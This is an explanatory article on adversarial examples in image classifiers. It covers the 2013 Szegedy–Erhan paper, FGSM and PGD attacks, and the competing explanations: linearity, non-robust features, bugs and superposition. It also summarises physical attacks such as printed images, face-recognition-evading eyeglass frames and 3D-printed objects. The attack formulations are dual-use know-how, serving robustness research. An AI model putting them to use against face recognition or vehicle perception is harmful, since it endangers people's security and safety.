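# How the adversarial examples co-discovered by Dumitru Erhan shaped robustness and AI safety research

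## What did Erhan and six co-authors find in 2013?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual illustration, a program correctly labels a photograph of a school bus, but labels it an ostrich after someone adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these inputs and reported that they could make one from every image, on every network, that they tried.

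The paper came out in December 2013. Its seven authors were Christian Szegedy, Ilya Sutskever and Dumitru Erhan of Google, Wojciech Zaremba and Joan Bruna of New York University, Ian Goodfellow of the University of Montreal, and Rob Fergus of New York University and Facebook. They presented two findings, the second of which is the famous one. The first is about what single units in a network represent. Erhan had published a method for studying this four years earlier.

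### Classifiers, gradients and norms

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one. These numbers can be scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An image with m numbers is a point in m-dimensional space, and an image classifier is a function that assigns each such point one of k labels. A neural network computes this function in layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear step, and passes on the result, called its activation.

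Training sets the network's weights. A loss function gives each of the network's answers a penalty, or loss, which is large when the correct label got a low probability. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It finds the direction of the adjustment from the gradient, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew a little.

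Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as well as the weights. With the weights held fixed, the input gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got brighter. Anyone who can read the weights can therefore adjust an image in much the way that training adjusts a network. The 2013 attack was a white-box attack, meaning that it relied on this access.

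The perturbation is the change an attacker adds to the input, and a norm measures its size. The L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The max norm is the largest change to any pixel. If all 784 pixels of a small digit image change by 0.06, the max norm is 0.06 and the L2 norm is 1.68. Szegedy and colleagues minimized the L2 norm but reported it divided by the square root of the number of pixels, a figure they called the distortion. In this example the distortion is 0.06, which can be read as a typical change per pixel.

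### Single units and random directions

Erhan had used the input gradient before, for a peaceful purpose. In the first layer of a network, a researcher can display a unit's weights as a picture and see what the unit responds to. Deeper layers offer no such picture. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, written at the University of Montreal, proposed to make one by searching for the input x, of fixed norm ρ, that maximizes the activation h of a chosen unit:

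x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, computed the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the image, took a step in that direction, rescaled the image to the allowed norm, and repeated until the activation stopped growing much. They had expected trouble because a third-layer unit is a complicated function that could have many separate peaks, but for a given unit, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some units in networks trained on handwritten digits produced shapes like digits, and some in networks trained on patches of natural images produced corners. When the patches grew from 12 by 12 pixels to 20 by 20, the search no longer settled on one pattern, but they still concluded that interpretation "is possible at the unit level".

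The 2013 attack is closely related to this method mathematically. Both fix the weights and optimize the input, but the attack starts from a real photograph, optimizes for a wrong label instead of a high activation, and penalizes any change to the photograph. Szegedy and colleagues cite the 2009 report among works that inspect single units, but do not name it as the origin of the attack.

They cite it in order to question it. One way to inspect a single unit is to take a set of images the network has not trained on and pick those that activate the unit most. Szegedy and colleagues did this for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found the expected similarities. The images for one unit showed digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another showed digits with a straight diagonal. Then they replaced the single unit with a random direction, which is a random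 weighted mixture of all the units in the layer, and picked the images that maximized the mixture. Those images resembled one another just as much. The images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, and those for another shared a round stroke at the top. The same thing happened with photographs in AlexNet, the image network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had published in 2012. If a random mixture looks as meaningful as a unit, then the meaning seems to belong to the layer as a whole, and there is no particular reason to visualize single units.

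This result casts doubt on the 2009 method's assumption that individual units are worth choosing, but not on its optimization. Gradient ascent would work as well on a random direction as on a unit. Szegedy and colleagues selected existing images rather than synthesizing new ones.

The evidence for the first finding was thin, though, because it consisted of rows of pictures that the authors judged by eye. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that people are very good at finding a theme in random collections, so one would want to know how much meaning they would find in the same number of images drawn at random. The 2013 paper has no such control.

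*Network Dissection* (2017) took the 2013 claim as its default hypothesis and tested it by counting matches between units and concepts instead of relying on human visual judgement. A unit matches a concept when the area of an image where it responds overlaps enough with the area people have labelled with that concept. The researchers applied a random rotation to a layer of AlexNet, which changes the axes but preserves all the information in the layer. If all directions were alike, the rotated axes should match concepts as well as the units do, but they matched them less well. In the group's later paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), individual units matched most concepts better than linear combinations of units did.

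The argument has since moved to language models, where opinion has also been shifting back towards individual neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire proposed a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Based on preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, taking each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A companion Goodfire study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning that they serve several unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they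 sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that researchers train to avoid working with neurons directly.

The 2013 claim was that single neurons are no easier to read than random directions. A large share of readable neurons does not by itself refute this, but evidence that random directions are harder to read would. The rotation test provided some evidence of that for image networks. Erhan's 2009 focus on single units looks better justified today than it did in December 2013.

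### The attack, step by step

The second finding starts from a classifier f, a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l of the attacker's choosing. The attacker wants the smallest perturbation r that produces the wrong label:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The last condition only requires that the result still be an image, with every pixel between black and white. The condition on the label is the awkward one. Labels flip abruptly, so it gives an optimizer no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore turned the requirement into a cost and minimized

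c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

over the same range of pixel values. The loss term is small when the network gives label l a high probability, so the optimizer must trade progress towards l against the size of the change. They ran the minimization with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and here keeps every pixel within its limits.

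The weight c sets how heavily the optimizer penalizes the size of the perturbation r relative to the loss. When c is near zero, the optimizer can easily reach l with a large perturbation. As c grows, the perturbation shrinks until it is too small to produce l. The closest adversarial example is therefore at the largest c that still works. Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the "minimum c", which would be correct if c multiplied the loss, but in their printed formula c multiplies the size of r, so the search should be for the maximum. The tiny distortions they report suggest that their code searched in the right direction, but a reader who implements the printed method literally will get needlessly large perturbations.

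Because a neural network's loss surface has many local minima, the procedure only approximates the smallest distortion that causes a misclassification. The distortions it finds are upper limits on that minimum, so a closer adversarial example may exist.

The perturbations that fooled AlexNet were invisible. The paper shows photographs of different subjects, each of which the network had labelled correctly, next to altered versions that it all labelled "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The authors stress that they chose the examples at random and did not select among the results. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or fewer than two steps per pixel on the usual scale of 255 brightness steps. They had the same success with QuocNet, a network of about a billion parameters that had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. A car detector built on top of it failed to recognize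 slightly altered cars.

On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each misclassified 1.64% of ordinary test digits. The attack reduced its accuracy on the training digits from 100% to 0% with an average distortion of 0.058. For a network with layers of 200 units, the same result took a distortion of 0.065. To show that the size of the change was not what mattered, Erhan and his co-authors also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large as these distortions. The noisy digits were barely legible, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

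Plain linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, failed just as readily. A distortion of 0.062 was enough to fool one trained with light weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Extreme weight decay raised this to 0.14, but that classifier got a fifth of ordinary test digits wrong. These results fit poorly with the paper's emphasis on deep networks, and a year later Goodfellow and others proposed a linear explanation of the whole effect.

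### The same examples on other networks

Szegedy and colleagues found that an adversarial example made for one network can also fool another, which researchers call transfer. They tested the examples made for each MNIST model on all the others. Examples made for the network with layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in the one with layers of 100 units, on training digits where it had otherwise made no mistakes. In the opposite direction, the error rate was 6.6%. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, a larger change than either set of adversarial changes, caused no errors in either network. These results were evidence against the idea that each network has its own accidental flaws, left over from its random starting weights and particular training images, because examples exploiting such flaws should be harmless to other networks.

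Those networks had all learned from the same digits, so for a harder test the researchers split the 60,000 training images in half and trained two networks on one half and a third on the other. They then made adversarial examples from the test digits for each network and checked whether they also fooled networks trained on the other half. They repeated the test after enlarging each perturbation to a distortion of 0.1.

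| Perturbation made for | Network under test | Error at original size (about 0.06) | Error when amplified to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10, first half | 100-100-10, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| 123-456-10, first half | 100-100-10, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100-10, second half | 100-100-10, first half | 8.2% | 27% |
| 100-100-10, second half | 123-456-10, first half | 8.2% | 50% |
| Gaussian noise | 100-100-10, second half | 2.4% | 2.7% |

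(The numbers in a network's name count the units in its layers; the final 10 are the ten digits.)

At their original size, the perturbations have a real but small effect. The second-half network got 5.9% of the perturbed digits wrong, compared with 2.1% of clean test digits, or about four extra mistakes per hundred images. The amplified perturbations are stronger evidence, since they caused 43% errors, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. Shared training data makes the attack much more effective. The same amplified examples caused 98% errors on the differently shaped network trained on their own half of the data. These results support the conclusion by Erhan and his co-authors that the examples remain hard for a network with different training data, "although their effectiveness decreases considerably".

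The transfer of adversarial examples between networks was enough to rule out pure accident. It also meant that an attacker might not need access to a model's weights, if a network they trained themselves could stand in for the target.

### What the authors made of it

The result was puzzling because a network that gets more than 98% of new digits right has evidently learned something general, yet it misclassifies images that a person can't tell apart from practically any of those digits. Erhan and his co-authors suggested, as a possibility, that adversarial examples are extremely rare but still found everywhere, "much like the rational numbers". A number drawn at random from the real line is almost certain to be irrational, though there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, a test set might never contain an adversarial example, even though a deliberate search finds one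 close to practically every image. They added that they did not have a deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

They also calculated a limit on how much a small change to the input could grow as it passed through AlexNet. A layer has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. For each of AlexNet's eight layers, an upper bound on L is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. The bounds were 2.75 for the first convolutional layer, between 7 and 11 for the next four, and between 3 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Multiplying the eight bounds gives about 790,000 for the whole network, ignoring the normalization steps between layers.

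This upper bound is very loose. Erhan and his co-authors point out that small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist, but large bounds do not show that any do. The calculation also doesn't explain why the examples transfer. The Carnegie Mellon notes call it "not very persuasive" because a Lipschitz constant describes a whole function, while the failures are local. It did suggest penalizing large bounds during training as a remedy.

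Erhan and his co-authors tried an early form of adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples made against its current weights. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. A 100-100-10 network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for carefully applied dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. The method improved results only when they perturbed each layer's outputs separately, rather than just the images, and trained the layers above on those perturbed outputs.

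All these percentages are for ordinary digits. Erhan and his co-authors give no error rate for a fresh attack on the retrained network, so the experiment shows that accuracy improved but not whether the network became harder to attack. The Carnegie Mellon notes raise the question of whether the training was "just shifting around the adversarial examples". Later researchers developed adversarial training into a defence and tested it against attacks.

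### Who deserves the credit

Erhan and his six co-authors showed that the best image networks of the day failed under changes nobody could see, and that the failures carried over to networks trained on different data. The idea of altering an input to fool a learned classifier was already about a decade old. Goodfellow (2016), one of the seven, gives a timeline in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley. It begins with Dalvi and colleagues, who fooled a spam filter in 2004, and continues with Biggio and colleagues, who fooled neural networks in 2013. The paper by Szegedy, Erhan and the other five comes next, with the modest and seemingly accurate description "fool ImageNet classifiers imperceptibly".

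The paper doesn't state what each of the seven contributed. Szegedy gives one account in Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*. He says the examples dated from 2011 and went unpublished for more than a year, perhaps almost two, until Zaremba proposed a joint paper on various odd properties of neural networks. Other contributors then withdrew their material because it wasn't interesting enough, leaving mostly adversarial examples, which would explain the paper's vague title.

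Drago Anguelov led the small Google team on which Szegedy and Erhan were experimenting with deep learning. In a podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *Drago Anguelov*, he recalls that Szegedy tried to detect objects by sending the signal for "cat" backwards through a classifier, expecting the pixels that lit up to show where the cat was. Instead, the image hardly changed, but the network gave it a different label. Szegedy spent perhaps two months looking for a bug, on MNIST and other data, before the team accepted that there was none. Anguelov dates this to "2013 or so", while Szegedy dates it to 2011, before AlexNet existed. Both men credit Szegedy with the discovery, and neither interview quotes Erhan or attributes a specific part of the work to him.

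In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave its first Test of Time award, for papers from its 2013 and 2014 meetings. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* was runner-up to Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. ICLR (2024) listed all seven authors and credited their idea with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences against them.

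## Why do adversarial examples exist?

Researchers don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews about half a dozen explanations. Researchers have tested the ideas that networks are too linear, that they rely on real but fragile patterns in their data, that training leaves accidental bugs in them, and that they pack more features into a layer than it has room for. Each idea has to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks and why random noise of the same size does little harm, both of which Erhan and his co-authors reported in 2013.

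### Small changes that add up

The 2013 paper described adversarial examples as rare pockets scattered throughout the input space. Goodfellow and Szegedy, who had co-written it, proposed a simpler explanation with Shlens in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum w·x of the pixels. A perturbation η changes the sum to

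w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The attacker can increase the weighted sum the most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Each pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight, so n pixels with an average weight size of m increase the sum by ε·m·n. This effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

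A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 numbers. If a linear model's weights have an average magnitude of m = 0.01, changing each number by ε = 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the weighted sum by ε·m·n, or about 10.5. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about ε·m·√n, or 0.03. The aligned perturbation shifts the sum nearly 400 times as far as random noise of the same size, which is why such noise has so little effect.

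A deep network is not a weighted sum, but over a short enough step its loss J is approximately one:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ

The input gradient ∇ₓJ now plays the part of the weights, so the same argument gives the best perturbation:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one pass of backpropagation per image, whereas the 2013 attack ran an optimizer for each one. With ε = 0.007, it fooled GoogLeNet, an image network that Erhan, Szegedy and seven others had described earlier that year. On the scale GoogLeNet uses for pixel values, that ε matches the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

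A single straight step usually caused an error, which would be unlikely if the loss curved sharply around each image. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM caused a 99.9% error rate in a softmax classifier, a linear model, and 89.4% in a deep maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or background. Training on random noise hardly helped. A maxout network trained on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel still got 86.2% of the FGSM examples wrong.

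Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction and found that the network misclassified it over a wide, continuous range of perturbation sizes ε. This fits badly with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. It also makes their transfer between networks less surprising, because a perturbation only has to point roughly along another network's gradient to fool it.

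That still requires different networks to have similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they do because they all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for the maxout network and ran them through two shallow models: the softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs near a stored point and is therefore far from linear. When both models erred, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The gap supports the linear account. But wrong answers chosen at random from nine digits would match only about 11% of the time, so even the RBF network agreed with the maxout network far more often than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to a linear component in the RBF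 network's behaviour, but it could equally be because some digits look alike.

Linearity describes a model's behaviour near an image well, but it doesn't account for everything a stronger attack can find there. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the allowed range after each. Some of the successful perturbations they found pointed against the gradient at the original image, and would have made a linear model more accurate. The match between perturbation and gradient also weakened as the perturbations grew.

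The role of n has held up better. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) reports that in experiments on one dataset, the average squared change in a successful attack fell about fifteenfold as image resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper leaves open whether the geometry of high dimensions, the data or the networks are responsible. Similarly, the linear account explains how faint changes add up, but not why training would give weight to such faint patterns.

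### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that adversarial examples may exist because image datasets contain patterns that predict the label on new images but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Training rewards accuracy, so a network will use any such pattern, whether or not a person can see it.

Their definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that for some ρ > 0

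E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ in the allowed set Δ, meaning that for some γ > 0

E[min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this stricter test. Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can always lower it by 0.5. The feature helps on ordinary images, but under attack the average falls to −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class on average.

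To show that such features matter in practice, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They began with an adversarially trained network, which they assumed relies on robust features. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random, adjusted its pixels until it produced the same activations as x in the network's last hidden layer, and gave it x's label. Any features the robust network doesn't use come from the random starting image, so they carry no information about the label. They then trained a new network on these "robustified" images using standard training. As a control, they built a second dataset from a network with no adversarial training.

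| Training data and method | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy, L2 ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified images, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control images, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

(Robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly under attack.)

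Changing only the data raised robust accuracy from 4% to 48%, so the training method alone can't explain the vulnerability. But when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* with a max-norm attack of 8/255, a standard size for CIFAR-10, the network trained on robustified images kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks still seemed to exploit non-robust features, which suggests that the removal of these features was far from complete and that the network had learned them again from the robustified images.

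The other experiment in the 2019 paper is stranger and, I think it is fair to say, more famous.

Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person. They took each image, chose a different target class, and used PGD to add a perturbation of L2 length at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network classify the image as the target. Then they relabelled the image as the target, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean photographs with their correct labels.

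With targets drawn at random, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image from a given class took the next class's label as its target. The visible content is misleading here, because a network that learns to give dog shapes the next label will get real dogs wrong. The new network still scored 43.7% on the correct labels and only 16.2% on labels shifted as in training, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the objects in the pictures.

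This result directly explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Because a new network could learn from the perturbations how to classify real photographs, they must contain patterns that belong to the data, not just one network's quirks. Any network trained on similar data is likely to learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them to fool one network can fool another. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five network designs on the fixed-target images. The original network's adversarial examples were more likely to fool the designs that learned more from these images.

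The feature account explains less about random noise, because its definitions cover only the worst perturbation. The linear account's explanation can also apply here. If a pattern is spread thinly over thousands of pixels, random changes to those pixels mostly cancel out.

### Leaks and bugs

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published a set of responses to the paper. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might also carry faint traces of robust features. Goh took ten features from a provably robust linear model and trained a classifier on the relabelled images using only those features. On the random-target set it reached 23.5% on real test images, so part of that set's 63.3% may come from leakage. On the fixed-target set it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so that set's 43.7% result is more reliable.

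*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran modified PGD so that each step pushed the target network towards the wrong label while keeping ten other networks, trained from different random starts, on the right one. With perturbations of max norm 8/255, these examples fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary PGD examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with the new examples, the resulting network scored 2.5% on the correct labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, because it had learned the wrong labels for the visible objects.

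The same response describes a dataset with no fragile patterns to exploit. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule resists changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a deep network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so overfitting caused the weakness.

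In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted these results. They wrote that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the dataset alone produces them. They said that overfitting and high dimensionality can also cause them, and that perhaps only some network designs learn the fragile features. They still claimed that fixing the bugs won't be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. They also pointed out that the examples that didn't transfer between networks were the ones that networks couldn't learn from, as the feature account predicts.

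Their reply is weaker where they cite the 43.7% and 16.2% scores as evidence that networks prefer non-robust features to robust ones. In Nakkiran's run with ordinary PGD and a max norm of 8/255, the order reversed, with 23.7% on the correct labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. The preference seems to depend on the attack.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common bugs are by training four more copies of a network from different random starts. They count an adversarial example as a bug if it barely changes the copies' combined answer. Under both their middle threshold and their looser one, the share of successful attacks that are bugs depends heavily on the attack size, ε. Under the looser threshold, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks at ε = 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Most of the smallest attacks therefore exploit accidents, but as ε grows, most reverse real patterns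 instead.

This measure defines bugs by their failure to transfer, so it can't explain that failure. An independent check applied the random crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training to both kinds of example. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the non-transferring ones returned to the correct label. Bugs appear to occupy small, sharply bounded regions, similar to the pockets described in the 2013 paper. That would explain why random noise seldom lands in them, but other accounts are still needed to explain transfer.

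In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied what non-robust features do when nobody is attacking. They ran the random-target experiment on five medical datasets. On tissue slides, a network trained only on the relabelled images reached 59.24% balanced accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this could be the leakage that Goh found, because the targets were random. They also compared whole networks, which avoids that problem. On the same slides, ordinary training scored 88.55% and adversarial training 76.08%, but after blurring, contrast changes and similar corruptions, ordinary training scored 24.89% and adversarial training 45.78%.

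Fragile patterns can also mislead a network on untouched photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 4.28% of ImageNet's validation images that an adversarially trained version got right. Removing fine detail corrected 31.8% of these errors. Any two networks will disagree on some images, so 4.28% is best read as an upper limit on the effect. When the researchers moved the fine detail to other photographs, the network gave them the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. This counts against the idea that non-robust features work on any photograph they are added to, but it is consistent with the 2019 definitions, under which a feature need only help on average and may depend on the whole image.

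### Too many features for the space

The most recent of the four accounts links adversarial examples to superposition, a way that networks store features. Gorton and Lewis (2025) make this link in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, building on a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues (2022). *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the same link.

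Suppose a layer represents each feature as a direction. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, some directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others, which is called interference. Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once and the network can learn to ignore small stray activations. But an attacker can activate many features that overlap a target feature, each by a small amount. If feature i overlaps the target by cᵢ and the attacker raises feature i by δᵢ, the target's activation changes by the sum of all the δᵢ·cᵢ. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear account, with features in place of pixels, and random changes cancel for the same reason.

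Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy model that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. The model stores more features when each one is rarer in the data, so they varied this rarity across 30 models to change the amount of superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. In the reverse test, adversarial training made the models more robust and also reduced superposition. Interference in the non-robust models was about twice that in the robust ones.

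They could run only the second test on ResNet18, a real image network, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They couldn't measure it directly either, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations and treated better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition. Reconstructions were better for the more robust networks. But the feature account predicts that too, because adversarial training might make a network drop its non-robust features, which would leave the autoencoder with fewer features to reconstruct.

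Superposition also explains transfer only if separately trained networks pack their features in similar ways, which these experiments don't test. It can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, because linear classifiers are vulnerable too, and they have no hidden layer to pack features into. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, then used FGSM to raise its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

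### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations can be true together. Linearity explains how faint changes add up, non-robust features explain why training gives weight to faint patterns and why attacks transfer, and bugs explain the examples that don't transfer. The main conflict is between the feature and superposition accounts, which differ on what a perturbation contains. It reverses evidence that the network was right to use, according to the feature account. Under superposition, it activates unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target, and a better-organized network could use the same evidence safely.

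An experiment could separate the two explanations by reducing superposition in a real image network while keeping its training data and clean accuracy fixed. If robust accuracy rose sharply, and perturbations made against the network could still teach a new one to classify real photographs, interference would be the main cause. If robust accuracy hardly changed, the main cause would be the fragile patterns themselves. The reverse experiment would remove the fragile patterns and leave superposition unchanged. The robustified images were an attempt to remove those patterns, but networks trained on them still relied on fragile patterns.

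## Do the attacks work in the physical world, and can training stop them?

Szegedy, Erhan and their co-authors fed their altered images directly to the network as numbers. Someone who wants to fool a car or a security camera usually can't do this. They can change an object in front of the camera, but the lighting, the distance and the camera itself also affect the pixels. These effects might wipe out a perturbation too faint for a person to see.

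### Printouts and eyeglass frames

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made adversarial examples for Google's Inception v3 image network, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and ran the cropped photographs through the same network. With FGSM and ε = 16 on a 0 to 255 scale, the network correctly classified 79.8% of the photographed clean images but only 36.4% of the photographed adversarial ones. Its accuracy on the adversarial images before printing was 36.3%, so printing and photographing them hardly weakened the attack.

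A more powerful attack survived printing and photography less well. It took many small steps towards the class that the network considered least likely, which cut accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files but only to 60.0% on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that printing and photography destroy its subtler perturbations more easily. They did not adapt either attack to the camera, and an attacker who did could presumably do better. But they also photographed every page roughly straight on, in normal indoor light, and the attacks might work less well in other conditions.

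In *Accessorize to a Crime*, published the same year, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. Perturbing whole faces digitally worked every time, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel, but printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9. They therefore confined the perturbation to the frames, which covered about 6% of the image, and let the colours there change by large amounts. They optimized a single pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer, and penalized abrupt colour changes and colours their printer couldn't reproduce.

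Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of networks trained to recognize them among 10 or 143 people. They avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of photographs, though one of them needed larger frames. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100%. One network misidentified a 41-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs. The wearers stood at a fixed distance with neutral expressions in a room without exterior windows, conditions closer to those at an office entrance than on a street.

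### Distance and angle

A car's camera sees a road sign from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this variation stops adversarial examples from working. They printed perturbed stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them, and ran the photos through YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those perturbed by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, the attack had almost no effect, as YOLO detected 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the perturbed ones.

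Distance didn't always help the network, though. A coarser perturbation, made with FGSM for a sign classifier, did more harm at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. Each pattern seemed to work only within its own range of distances, and a passing car would classify the sign correctly outside that range. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

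Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it was possible. Let T be a distribution of random transformations t, each of which turns a surface pattern x′ into a picture that a camera might take of it. For a target label y′, they maximized the average over T:

E[log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x))]

The first term rewards a high probability for the target label, and the second penalizes visible differences from the original pattern x, with λ setting the balance. At each step, the program draws a new batch of views, computes the gradient through each one, and uses the average to update the pattern. This favours patterns that work from most views over those that work only at half a metre. The signs that Lu and colleagues tested failed at other distances because they came from attacks on single images. An attacker who knows roughly how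 the views will vary can optimize for that variation.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial surface patterns and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and a baseball in 10%. Perturbations generally have to be larger to work across a wider range of views. Still, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that perturbations of at most 16/255 can survive printing if the attack accounts for the printer and camera. Ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations did not survive the same printer, but the adapted ones reduced accuracy to zero in many cases.

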